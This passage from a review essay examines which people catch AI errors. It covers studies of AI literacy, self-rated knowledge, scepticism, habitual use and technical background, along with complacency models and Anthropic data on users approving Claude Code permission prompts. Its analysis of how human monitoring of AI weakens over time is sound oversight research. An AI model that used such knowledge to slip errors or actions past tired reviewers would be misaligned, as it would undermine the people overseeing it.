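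Even so, this is the best evidence here that tested AI knowledge helps people resist bad advice, and it goes against a strong version of the claim that technical familiarity makes overseers worse. It would be a mistake to set it against studies that find no benefit from "AI literacy" without checking how they measured it. In Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, 432 undergraduates predicted the output of short Python programs with help from a chatbot that gave misleading advice on six of 14 problems. They followed 86% of the misleading advice and rejected only about 2% of the correct advice. Their AI literacy had a correlation of 0.03 with how often they accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, which is practically nothing. But the students rated their own literacy by agreeing or disagreeing with four statements. So the result is about self-rated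 AI knowledge, and it leaves open whether students who really knew more would have done better. (Overconfidence may be part of the reason that the two measures come apart.)

### Wanting to use AI

If people who know more about AI take less of its advice, they might also be less keen to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (*Journal of Marketing*, 2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel found that they usually are. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 senior executives at an insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those with higher AI literacy.

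In most of their seven studies, Tully and colleagues measured knowledge of AI with proper tests, one with 25 items and another with 17. Students with lower scores were more willing to use AI for their assignments, and in another study people with lower scores reported using AI more over the previous six months. Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. They argue that people who don't know how a program can write a poem or judge a joke are more likely to feel awe when it does, and that awe makes AI attractive. People with higher scores generally rated AI as more capable and more ethical, and feared it less, so a higher opinion of AI's abilities doesn't explain why people with lower scores were more drawn to it.

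This seems to conflict with the aircraft experiment, where people with the least AI background were slightly warier of AI. The conflict is partly due to how the studies grouped people. The bottom of Horowitz and Kahn's index includes people who have barely heard of AI, whereas Tully and colleagues sorted people by test scores alone. On Horowitz and Kahn's quiz, the lowest scorers switched almost as often as anyone, and the highest scorers switched less. If that drop is real, the two sets of results are fairly consistent.

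But Tully and colleagues measured receptivity, which they define as an inclination to use AI. Their participants said whether they used AI or would like to, or whether they would prefer an AI or a person to do a task. They did not have to find any mistakes. Someone who finds AI magical may check it less, which would be a good reason to worry about less knowledgeable overseers, but that is a guess, because the studies did not measure checking.

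The link between knowledge and receptivity also depends on the task. In the last of the seven studies, it reversed for tasks that don't seem to need distinctively human qualities, and people with more knowledge were more receptive to AI. The researchers give logic and computation as examples of what such tasks involve. Much of overseers' work is like that, including checking whether a function subtracts refunds, so more knowledgeable reviewers may be happier to let the AI do it.

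Receptivity can also distort a comparison between reviewers. If two people each catch 60% of an AI's errors, but one uses it for 50 tasks a month and the other for 10, the heavier user will miss five times as many errors. An employer who saw only the totals might conclude that the heavier user was the worse reviewer.

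## Do confidence in one's own AI knowledge and a favourable view of AI go with missed errors?

An employer might choose who checks AI output by asking people how well they understand AI, which is easier than testing them, or by noticing who likes it, which is easier still. Pitts and colleagues' experiment gave little reason to rely on self-ratings, because undergraduates' ratings of their own AI literacy had almost no connection with how well they handled a chatbot's advice. Another finding suggests that people who think they understand AI are worse at judging the work they do with it.

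### People who say they understand AI

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test to work on with ChatGPT. *Computers in Human Behavior* later published the work as *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem, then choose an answer and rate their confidence in it. At the end, they estimated how many of the 20 they had got right. In a second study, 245 people did the same and 207 worked without AI. Both groups expected a bonus for an accurate estimate.

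| | With ChatGPT, first study | With ChatGPT, second study | Without AI, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate of own score | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT scored about 13.7 by itself. So working with it raised people's scores by three or four points, but on average they would have done slightly better by copying all its answers. They also thought they had done much better than they had. ChatGPT probably wasn't the cause, because people without it overestimated by just as much. (The first study had suggested otherwise, but it had no control group. It compared participants with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI in an earlier experiment.)

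Normally, people who do badly on these problems overestimate the most, which is the Dunning-Kruger effect that Horowitz and Kahn used to explain their curve. Fernandes and colleagues report that the effect disappears when people use AI. In their model, a person with skill θ solves a problem with probability Φ(θ), but their estimate of their own score reflects a probability of

Φ((θ + *b*) / σ)

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a percentage, the reverse of the function z in the formula for d′. A positive *b* means that people overestimate in general. If σ is 1, the inflation is the same at every level of skill. If σ is above 1, people give similar estimates whatever their skill, so weak performers overestimate more. Without AI, σ was 1.78 in the earlier experiment and 1.53 in the second study. With ChatGPT it was 1.01 and 1.13, and neither figure differed reliably from 1.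 In plain numbers the weakest performers were still the furthest out, by 4.5 problems in the first study compared with 1.7 for the best, but the best had less room to overestimate.

Fernandes and colleagues then looked at whether AI literacy made people better judges of their own scores. They used the SNAIL, a 31-item scale on which people rate themselves, so it measures self-rated AI knowledge. It has three parts, and these are their correlations with overestimating and with the score itself:

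| Self-rated ability | Overestimating (first study, second study) | Actual score (first study, second study) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21, 0.20 | −0.06, −0.04 |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10, 0.14 | 0.06, 0.08 |
| Practical application | 0.05, 0.09 | 0.06, 0.12 |

Only technical understanding was reliably linked to overestimating in both studies, and the link was weak. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Judging by the spread of scores and estimates, a person one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding would overestimate by about 0.7 or 0.8 of a problem more than the average person. That's a small addition to an error of nearly four problems that almost everybody made.

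The link may also have little to do with AI. People who rate themselves generously on one thing may do so on another, and both of these measures are self-ratings. The second study included a group that worked without AI, but Fernandes and colleagues didn't give that group the scale, so we can't tell whether people who claim to understand AI also overestimate their scores when they work without it. Participants also filled in the scale after the problems, so some may have claimed to understand AI because they believed they had just used it well.

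Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's news release about the work, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Elsewhere, the release more accurately attributes the effect to users who considered themselves more AI literate. Fernandes and colleagues list self-reported literacy among their study's limitations and say that people with limited knowledge may overrate their literacy. Neither study shows that people who would pass a quiz on AI judge their own work less accurately.

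### Does overestimating a score mean missing errors?

People who overestimate their score do not necessarily miss more errors. ChatGPT got about six of the 20 problems wrong. Someone who fixed three of those and thought they had fixed all six would overestimate their score by three, but would still have caught more errors than someone who fixed none and knew it.

The scores are better evidence about error-catching than the estimates. Everyone had the same ChatGPT, so scores differed largely because of which of its mistakes people fixed and which of its correct answers they spoiled, though some people may also have got better answers out of it. Self-rated technical understanding had almost no correlation with the score in either study. So people who claimed to understand AI don't seem to have done worse overall, but we can't tell from the scores whether they caught fewer errors and made up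 for it by spoiling fewer correct answers.

Two other results are more worrying for oversight. After 40 minutes with ChatGPT, which was wrong on about six of the 20 problems, participants in the first study guessed that it would have solved about 17.7 of them alone. (Some people must have given impossible answers above 20, but two groups with no sign of such answers also averaged about 18.) About 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Fernandes and colleagues don't report whether people who claimed more technical understanding also had a higher opinion of ChatGPT, which would be better evidence of how they'd do as overseers than their guesses about their own scores.

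The other result concerns how well participants' confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Given one of each from the same participant, the chance that they were more confident in the right one averaged 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In the second study, people who rated their technical understanding higher did worse on this measure, with a correlation of −0.21. In the first study the correlation was −0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. If the second study's figure is right, people who claim to understand AI are slightly worse at knowing which of their answers to recheck. But they were also more confident overall, and when someone is nearly certain of every answer, their confidence can't differ much between right and wrong ones.

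### Overrating one's own skill

People can also overrate their skill at the task, which seems to make them rely on AI less. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people answered logical reasoning questions alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answers. The advice was right on four of the first six questions and wrong on two. Participants then estimated how many of their six final answers were right, and the researchers grouped them by whether the estimate was too low, accurate or too high.

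| | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |

The people who overestimated themselves took less of the AI's advice, but they were the least likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. They were also the least likely to accept right advice. Each person received only two wrong pieces of advice, so the bottom row depends on at most two decisions per person. Some people would have had none, because their first answers were wrong too.

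A more basic problem is that the researchers used the same six questions to sort people and to measure how they used the advice. Two people might both guess that they got four right. If one accepts good advice and gets four, while the other rejects it and gets two, the study classes the first as accurate and the second as an overestimator. Since the advice was usually right, rejecting it would lead the study to class people as overestimators even if overconfidence had no effect on reliance.

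The researchers tried to change people's self-assessment directly. About half the participants took a tutorial of four more questions, with feedback that explained their mistakes. Afterwards, those who had overestimated themselves improved slightly on six new questions, from 46% to 51%, while those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have left the second group feeling superior to the AI. A simpler explanation is that people who score unusually high or low on six questions tend to score closer to the average on the next six. Across all participants, the tutorial made no reliable difference to accuracy or reliance.

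An earlier experiment with a strategy game, cited in *Knowing About Knowing*, still gives some support to the direction of the result. People who considered themselves very familiar with the task said they trusted an intelligent assistant more, but they relied on it less. Overseers who are confident that they know the work may therefore make different mistakes from those who are confident that they know AI, and asking candidates how confident they feel would not distinguish between them.

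### Sceptics and enthusiasts

The best evidence about attitude to AI comes from a task that closely resembles real oversight. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. For each of ten tables, they saw a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" and said whether it was correct.

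The researchers had in fact written the statements themselves, and based the seeded errors on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. They made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong to test whether a first impression of the AI would last, but this made no difference. The results come from the other seven figures, four of which were wrong.

Beck and colleagues had attitude data for only 1,230 participants, who had answered six questions about AI and automation in a survey a week earlier. The researchers presented the survey and the later task as unrelated, so the survey probably hadn't made participants more wary.

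The more sceptical half of this group missed fewer of the wrong figures than the more favourable half but flagged more of the correct ones, and was more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues chart the rates for each quarter of the attitude scale but do not state the numbers in the text.

They do describe attitude as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics. After they controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, a favourable view of AI still went with lower accuracy and more missed errors. Some demographic differences were reliable too. People aged 35 and over missed fewer errors than younger people, and men were more accurate than women and raised fewer false alarms. The 1,554 participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the enthusiasts. An employer who recruited from the same website without asking about attitudes would therefore probably get people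 who miss more errors than the sceptics did.

### Are sceptics more discerning, or do they only flag more?

Sceptics may have been more accurate because they flagged figures more readily, rather than because they were better at telling wrong figures from right ones. More than half of the seven figures in the test were wrong, which is unusual for a useful AI, and flagging more readily raises accuracy when most outputs are wrong.

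Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, and 31% of figures that broke the rules about what to count. If there was one error of each of these four kinds, they caught about two-thirds of the errors. Overall accuracy was also about two-thirds, so they must have wrongly flagged about a third of the correct figures. These rates give a rough estimate of 0.9 for d′, which measures how well people told wrong figures from correct ones.

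Now suppose an enthusiast and a sceptic both have that d′, but the sceptic has a lower threshold for flagging:

| | Enthusiast | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures flagged | 55% | 75% |
| Correct figures wrongly flagged | 23% | 42% |
| Right decisions if four figures in seven are wrong | 64% | 68% |
| Right decisions if one figure in 20 is wrong | 76% | 59% |

The sceptic is more accurate than the enthusiast on a test like Beck and colleagues', but is no better at telling the AI's errors from its correct answers. With an AI that is usually right, the sceptic would be much less accurate than the enthusiast but would still catch more errors.

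These two reviewers are invented. Another part of the experiment suggests that the real sceptics may have been not only readier to flag figures but also a little better at telling wrong figures from right ones. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged a figure. They flagged fewer figures, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms, presumably because flagging now meant more work. If flagging more were enough to raise accuracy on these tables, this group's accuracy should have been lower than the other group's. It was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. So readiness to flag may not explain all of the sceptics' advantage. But having to find the right value may also have made people read the tables more carefully, which would have hidden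 any loss of accuracy from flagging less.

Some of the errors would have been hard for a sceptic to catch on suspicion alone. In another case, a table from BlackBerry, the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing that companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways. Only 21% of participants judged the figure correctly, and a low opinion of AI would have been one more reason to reject it.

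### What might be behind the attitude?

Beck and colleagues report no measure of what participants knew about AI or how often they used it. Sceptics might have checked more carefully because they disliked AI, because they knew more about how it fails, or because they were generally careful and reluctant to take anyone's word for things. These explanations would lead to different hiring decisions. If the last is right, an employer should look for careful people, whatever their opinion of AI.

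Shaw and Nave (2026) offer some support for that explanation in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Surrender was more common among people who trusted AI more, which fits Beck and colleagues' result, and among people with less drive for effortful thought.

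Someone who enjoys effortful thought might well be more sceptical of AI, and would probably also read a table of emissions more closely. Beck and colleagues didn't measure thinking style, so their results can't show whether attitude to AI has an effect of its own. Surrender also isn't the same as missing errors, because accepting an output without scrutiny does no harm when the AI is right, though it means missing any errors when the AI is wrong.

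Making people more sceptical might therefore help less than choosing people who are already sceptical. Peters and Scharlau's participants accepted almost as much advice when told to be cautious as when they were not, and teachers who distrust AI still sometimes leave its errors uncorrected. None of these studies tested whether changing people's attitudes helps them catch more errors.

Beck and colleagues suggest that their result extends to AI researchers, who probably view the technology more favourably than most people and so might miss more errors if they evaluate AI systems themselves. This is plausible, but the study's participants were crowd workers, who differ from AI researchers in much more than attitude. Knowledge and enthusiasm also don't necessarily go together, since Tully and colleagues found that people who score higher on AI knowledge are usually less keen to use it.

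## Does using AI often make people check it less, or check it better?

People who like AI probably use it more, but using AI could affect how people check it, whatever their opinion of it. Each session gives users some evidence of how reliable an AI is, and with a good AI most of that evidence is reassuring. It should reassure them only to the extent that they would have noticed the AI's mistakes.

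### How a reliable machine stops people looking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people who supervise automated systems. They used "complacency" to mean poor monitoring of a machine that seems to be working, and found that it occurs when other tasks compete with the machine for people's attention.

An operator might have to steer by hand while an automated system monitors the engine gauges. Neglecting the steering causes problems immediately, but neglecting the gauges doesn't as long as the system monitors them correctly, so the operator checks them less and less. When the system then misses a fault, the operator is looking elsewhere and misses it too. Unless something else reveals the fault, the operator assumes the system worked, continues to trust it, and has even less reason to check the gauges next time.

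Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

It would be a mistake to put all of this down to laziness, since a perfectly rational person could do the same. Suppose someone starts with no view about an AI, and treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. They then check *n* outputs and find them all correct. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so high error rates now look much less likely than low ones. Averaging over all the possible rates, weighted by how well each explains the run, gives

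chance that the next output is wrong = 1 / (*n* + 2)

This is 50% before they have seen anything, 10% after eight correct outputs and 1% after 98.

Suppose a check takes three minutes and always finds any error, while a missed error takes an hour to fix. Checking saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 3/60, or 5%. After 18 correct outputs the chance is exactly 5%, so checking takes as much time as it saves on average. After 19 it is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the person stops checking.

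It makes sense to stop checking if the AI's error rate is steady and its failures soon become visible. If the true rate is 2%, unchecked errors waste an average of 1.2 minutes per output, which is less time than a check takes. A person who stops too soon will find out. With *k* known errors among *n* outputs, the formula becomes (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). If the 20th output is wrong, the estimate rises to 2/22, or 9%, and the person starts checking again. They won't stop until they have seen 39 outputs in total with only that one error.

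The same policy fails badly when errors stay hidden. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, about one user in seven will see 19 correct outputs in a row and stop checking. About 20 errors will then get through over the next 200 outputs. A user who counts each unchecked output as correct will by then estimate the error rate at below 0.5%. A more careful user won't count unchecked outputs as evidence, but their estimate will stay at 4.8%, so they will have no reason to start checking again either.

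Imperfect checks make this worse. If people's checks find only 60% of errors, and they don't realise it, the AI will seem to be wrong 6% of the time instead of 10%, and nearly a third of people will see 19 apparently correct outputs in a row.

The formula also assumes that the next output is like the previous ones. Someone who has watched an agent write 19 date-formatting functions knows little about how it will handle refunds. This assumption probably often fails, since people tend to give harder jobs to a tool that has done well on easy ones. Checking one output in ten at random would expose either problem, but slowly. With a 10% error rate, the checker would find the first error after about 100 outputs on average and would have missed about nine others.

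### Fifty prompts later

Checking can also get worse within a single session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

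The complacency account predicts this, but there are reasons to be careful with the figures. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, so poor human performance helped its case. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. People who click through prompts quickly also see more of them, so the testers who got past 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. If those refusals became less frequent over time too, the testers may have become readier to approve everything, which would let more dangerous commands through even if they were no worse at recognising danger.

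In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. But when the agent presents a plan for approval, they reject 39%. So people who wave commands through don't wave everything through. A plan is often not what the user wanted, which gives them a reason to keep reading plans, while the commands are nearly always harmless. (Rejecting a plan isn't the same as catching an error, of course. The user may just prefer another approach.)

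### Clinicians who had used AI before

Using fifty prompts in an afternoon differs from using AI regularly for months. To study the effect of regular use, researchers need to show the same wrong advice to people with and without a history of using AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 American clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of the three, and each cause has its own treatment.

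Every clinician worked through nine cases based on real patients, the first three without help. In the other six, the AI scored each of the three diagnoses from 0 to 100, with 50 or more suggesting that the patient had the condition. In three of these six cases, the AI got at least one diagnosis badly wrong. One group of clinicians saw all the scores. For the other group, the AI used selective prediction, withholding the misleading scores and displaying a message that it deferred to the clinician.

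On the diagnoses where the AI was unreliable, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the AI's misleading scores and 55% when the AI withheld them. Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians then failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken a withheld score to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this.

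At the end, 78 clinicians said that they had used a clinical decision support tool in their practice before, and 181 said that they hadn't:

| | Prior experience | No prior experience |
|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions, no AI | 61% | 64% |
| Right treatment decisions, misleading scores shown | 52% | 52% |
| Right treatment decisions, misleading scores withheld | 61% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed, no AI | 35% | 30% |
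| Needed treatments missed, misleading scores shown | 38% | 43% |
| Needed treatments missed, misleading scores withheld | 37% | 43% |

Misleading scores lowered accuracy by 9 points among the experienced clinicians and 12 among the others. When the AI withheld its scores, missed treatments rose by 2 points among the experienced clinicians and 13 among the others. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that people who have used AI may understand its weaknesses better.

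The study was too small to test whether these differences were larger than chance would produce, and I have several other reasons not to rely on them.

With misleading scores on screen, both groups had 52% accuracy, and the inexperienced clinicians lost more only because they had started higher. Different starting points also explain nearly half of the gap in missed treatments. The clinicians gave diagnoses as well as treatments, and Jabbour and colleagues had named diagnostic accuracy in advance as the main outcome. It fell by 9 and 10 points in the two groups, and missed cases rose by 5 and 8 points when the AI did not show its scores.

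The experienced clinicians were also older, more often men and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Misleading scores lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and 18 points among the other professions, so medical training could explain the small difference in accuracy between the experienced clinicians and the rest. It does not explain the gap in missed treatments well, because missed treatments rose by about the same amount among physicians and non-physicians when the AI gave no scores.

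Here, too, "experience" meant limited use. Only four of the 78 used a decision support tool with more than half of their patients, and three said they never used one. The study therefore compares a little exposure with none. It found no sign that a little exposure makes clinicians easier to mislead, but it can't show what happens to people who use AI all day.

### What the logs of a coding agent record

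Anthropic can observe how programmers use its coding agent, Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users at different levels of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, though, so they may not have been complacent. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic thinks newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

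We can't tell from either interpretation whether experienced users catch more errors, because the logs don't record which of the agent's actions were wrong. Suppose a newcomer gives the agent easy jobs, and interrupts to correct two of the five turns in 100 where it goes wrong. An experienced user gives it harder jobs, and interrupts to correct three of the 15 turns in 100 where it goes wrong. The experienced user makes more corrections but catches only 20% of the errors, compared with the newcomer's 40%. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain some of the rise in interruptions.

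Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by apparent cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about three turns out of 100. Counting interruptions also leaves out errors that people find later, when they read the finished code.

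Fewer interventions can be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Individual users may also have changed less than the figures suggest. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have turned this off simply because they had learned where the setting was. Others may have caught the agent in a serious mistake in the first week and stopped using it, so they would be missing from the experienced group, which includes only people who reached 750 sessions. When researchers have planted bugs in an agent's code, programmers with more experience of agents were not reliably better or worse at catching them.

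### What exposure teaches

Frequent use can teach people to recognise some features of AI output. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge whether a human or an AI had written each of 60 articles, half of which came from GPT-4o. Four people who never used language models, or didn't use them for writing, labelled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI. Five people who often used them for writing labelled 93% and about 4% as AI. The d′, which measures how well each group told the two kinds of article apart, was about 0.1 for the first group and 3.2 for the second. The first group was nearly as confident as the second.

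These figures exaggerate the effect of frequent use, because Russell and colleagues were looking for the best human detectors and selected people who did well. One of the five had stood out in a pilot. To find the other four, the researchers recruited ten more people who often used language models and had a background in writing or editing. Each recruit judged five difficult articles, and those who got at least four right went on to the full set. Only four of the ten passed both stages.

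The type of use seems to matter too. One of the four poor detectors used ChatGPT and other models every day, but worked in finance and operations. The good detectors mostly edited, proofread or wrote for a living, and they knew which words and phrases AI overuses, whereas the others tended to suspect any fancy word. An editor who corrects AI drafts can learn what AI writing looks like because they know an AI wrote them, but a programmer who approves the refund function doesn't learn to recognize that kind of error because they don't find out that the function was wrong.

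A skill people learn this way can go out of date. One of the five flagged 93% of GPT-4o's paraphrased articles but only 17% of those from o1-pro, a newer model. This person took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, the same person flagged none of its articles.

The experiment has limited relevance to oversight. Overseers usually know that an AI produced the work and need to know whether it is right, but Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy. Still, the experiment shows that people can learn the recurring patterns in AI output by using AI, without formal training. The engineers who described code that keeps running in a damaged state may have learned about AI's errors in the same way, after enough of those errors had been found.

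Exposure to AI may also weaken skills that people already have. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The drop was six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected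 that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause, according to Fortune (2025).

A comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes, such as the season or a change in the patients. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 and over as in younger people. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But if doctors tended to use the software on patients who were at higher risk for other reasons, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The review found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

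Budzyń and colleagues measured what doctors found with the AI switched off, so there were no AI errors for them to catch. The result still matters for omission errors, because a doctor has to find any adenoma the software fails to mark. Suppose the software misses 50 adenomas, and a doctor would once have spotted 30 of them. If that doctor's unaided detection falls by a fifth, roughly the relative drop in the study, they will spot about 24. This assumes that the loss carries over to procedures with the software on, which the study did not test. The loss would not necessarily lead doctors to make more commission errors, such as accepting a mark on harmless tissue.

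Beginners may respond differently from experienced doctors. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with the software did better on quality measures in their later, independent colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. This is plausibly because every correct mark shows a trainee what an adenoma looks like, which an experienced doctor already knows. But the study included only six doctors, so the ones who trained with AI may have been better to begin with.

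## Do people with a technical AI background judge AI output better than others?

Data scientists and machine learning engineers build and fix AI systems, so unlike most people who use AI, they have to learn how it works. That might seem to make them the obvious people to check its output. One early study tested whether they noticed faults in the data behind a model when given charts that explained its predictions.

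### What data scientists missed

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about problems they often ran into at work, then built those problems into an exercise for 11 data scientists at a large technology company. The exercise used 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant had a tool that charted how the model used facts such as age and education.

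The researchers had replaced the real age of a tenth of the people with high incomes with 38, the average age in the data. Programmers sometimes fill in missing ages with the average. The model therefore learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to be well paid, which produced a spike in the age chart.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Ages replaced with 38 | 4 |
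| The same type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data from 1994 used to make predictions about today | 10 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, but this overstates their ability, because the researchers asked outright whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, which practically gives the problem away. The first four rows are closer to an overseer's job, and there the data scientists noticed 11 of a possible 44 problems, or 25%. The rate was this low even though a question directed them to the relevant part of the data each time, and any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more tests, counted as noticing.

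They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers scrambled the charts so that the facts that mattered least to the model appeared to matter most. People who saw the scrambled charts had less confidence in the model, but they were no less willing to put it into use and no more likely to mention a suspicion. About two-thirds of all participants considered the model ready. Fewer than 6% could accurately explain the scores on any of the three kinds of chart. (In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of ten practitioners managed to answer questions with a different explanation tool, but they too struggled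 with some of the ideas behind it.)

More experienced people read the charts more accurately, had less confidence in the model and were less willing to use it. This is encouraging, but the correlation between experience and confidence was only −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence. The result is also hard to interpret because everyone judged a model trained on the same faulty data. Without a sound model for comparison, we can't tell whether experienced people recognised the faults or were just more reluctant to approve any model.

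In a later experiment, however, previous experience with machine learning or explanation tools did not protect people from mistakes. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, gave 119 machine learning practitioners the same census data, with its false ages and duplicated education records. Some received ready-made charts, while a control group had to find or write code for most of the charts they wanted. People with ready-made charts spent about a fifth as long on the task, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools took more effort to use and didn't solve the problem. Scepticism and lower confidence tended to go with accurate answers.

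The researchers think that people stopped at the first answer that seemed good enough. They give the example of a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Suppose it predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived. Changing the passenger's age to 70 might seem to reverse the prediction, because older passengers were less likely to survive, but the prediction stays the same because the passenger was in first class. People who know a lot about models can presumably invent a plausible but wrong explanation like this as easily as anyone.

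The two results on experience may be compatible. The survey measured accuracy with questions such as which fact a chart showed as third most important, and someone can answer that correctly without doubting what the chart shows. Both results come from exploratory analyses, so neither is firm. Both studies recruited only people with machine learning experience. A catch rate of 25% is poor, but people without that experience might have done worse.

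### Why AI students trusted the numbers

In *The Who in XAI* (2021, final version 2024), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education.

Everyone watched videos of three robots trying to cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they commented on them. The first gave reasons in English, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. The second only announced its moves, such as "I will stand still". The third displayed a column of numbers, its estimates of how good each possible move was. The researchers didn't tell participants what the numbers were or which move each one belonged to.

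Both groups put unwarranted faith in these numbers. Some of the online workers took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. One, quoted in Lahaye (2024), *Explainable AI*, couldn't understand the output and so "deemed it to be intelligent". The AI students thought the numbers would be useful. One felt able to do "more with numbers", and another was impressed that the robot seemed to use mathematics to choose its moves. According to VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021), the researchers concluded that the students saw diagnostic value in the numbers "even when their meaning was unclear".

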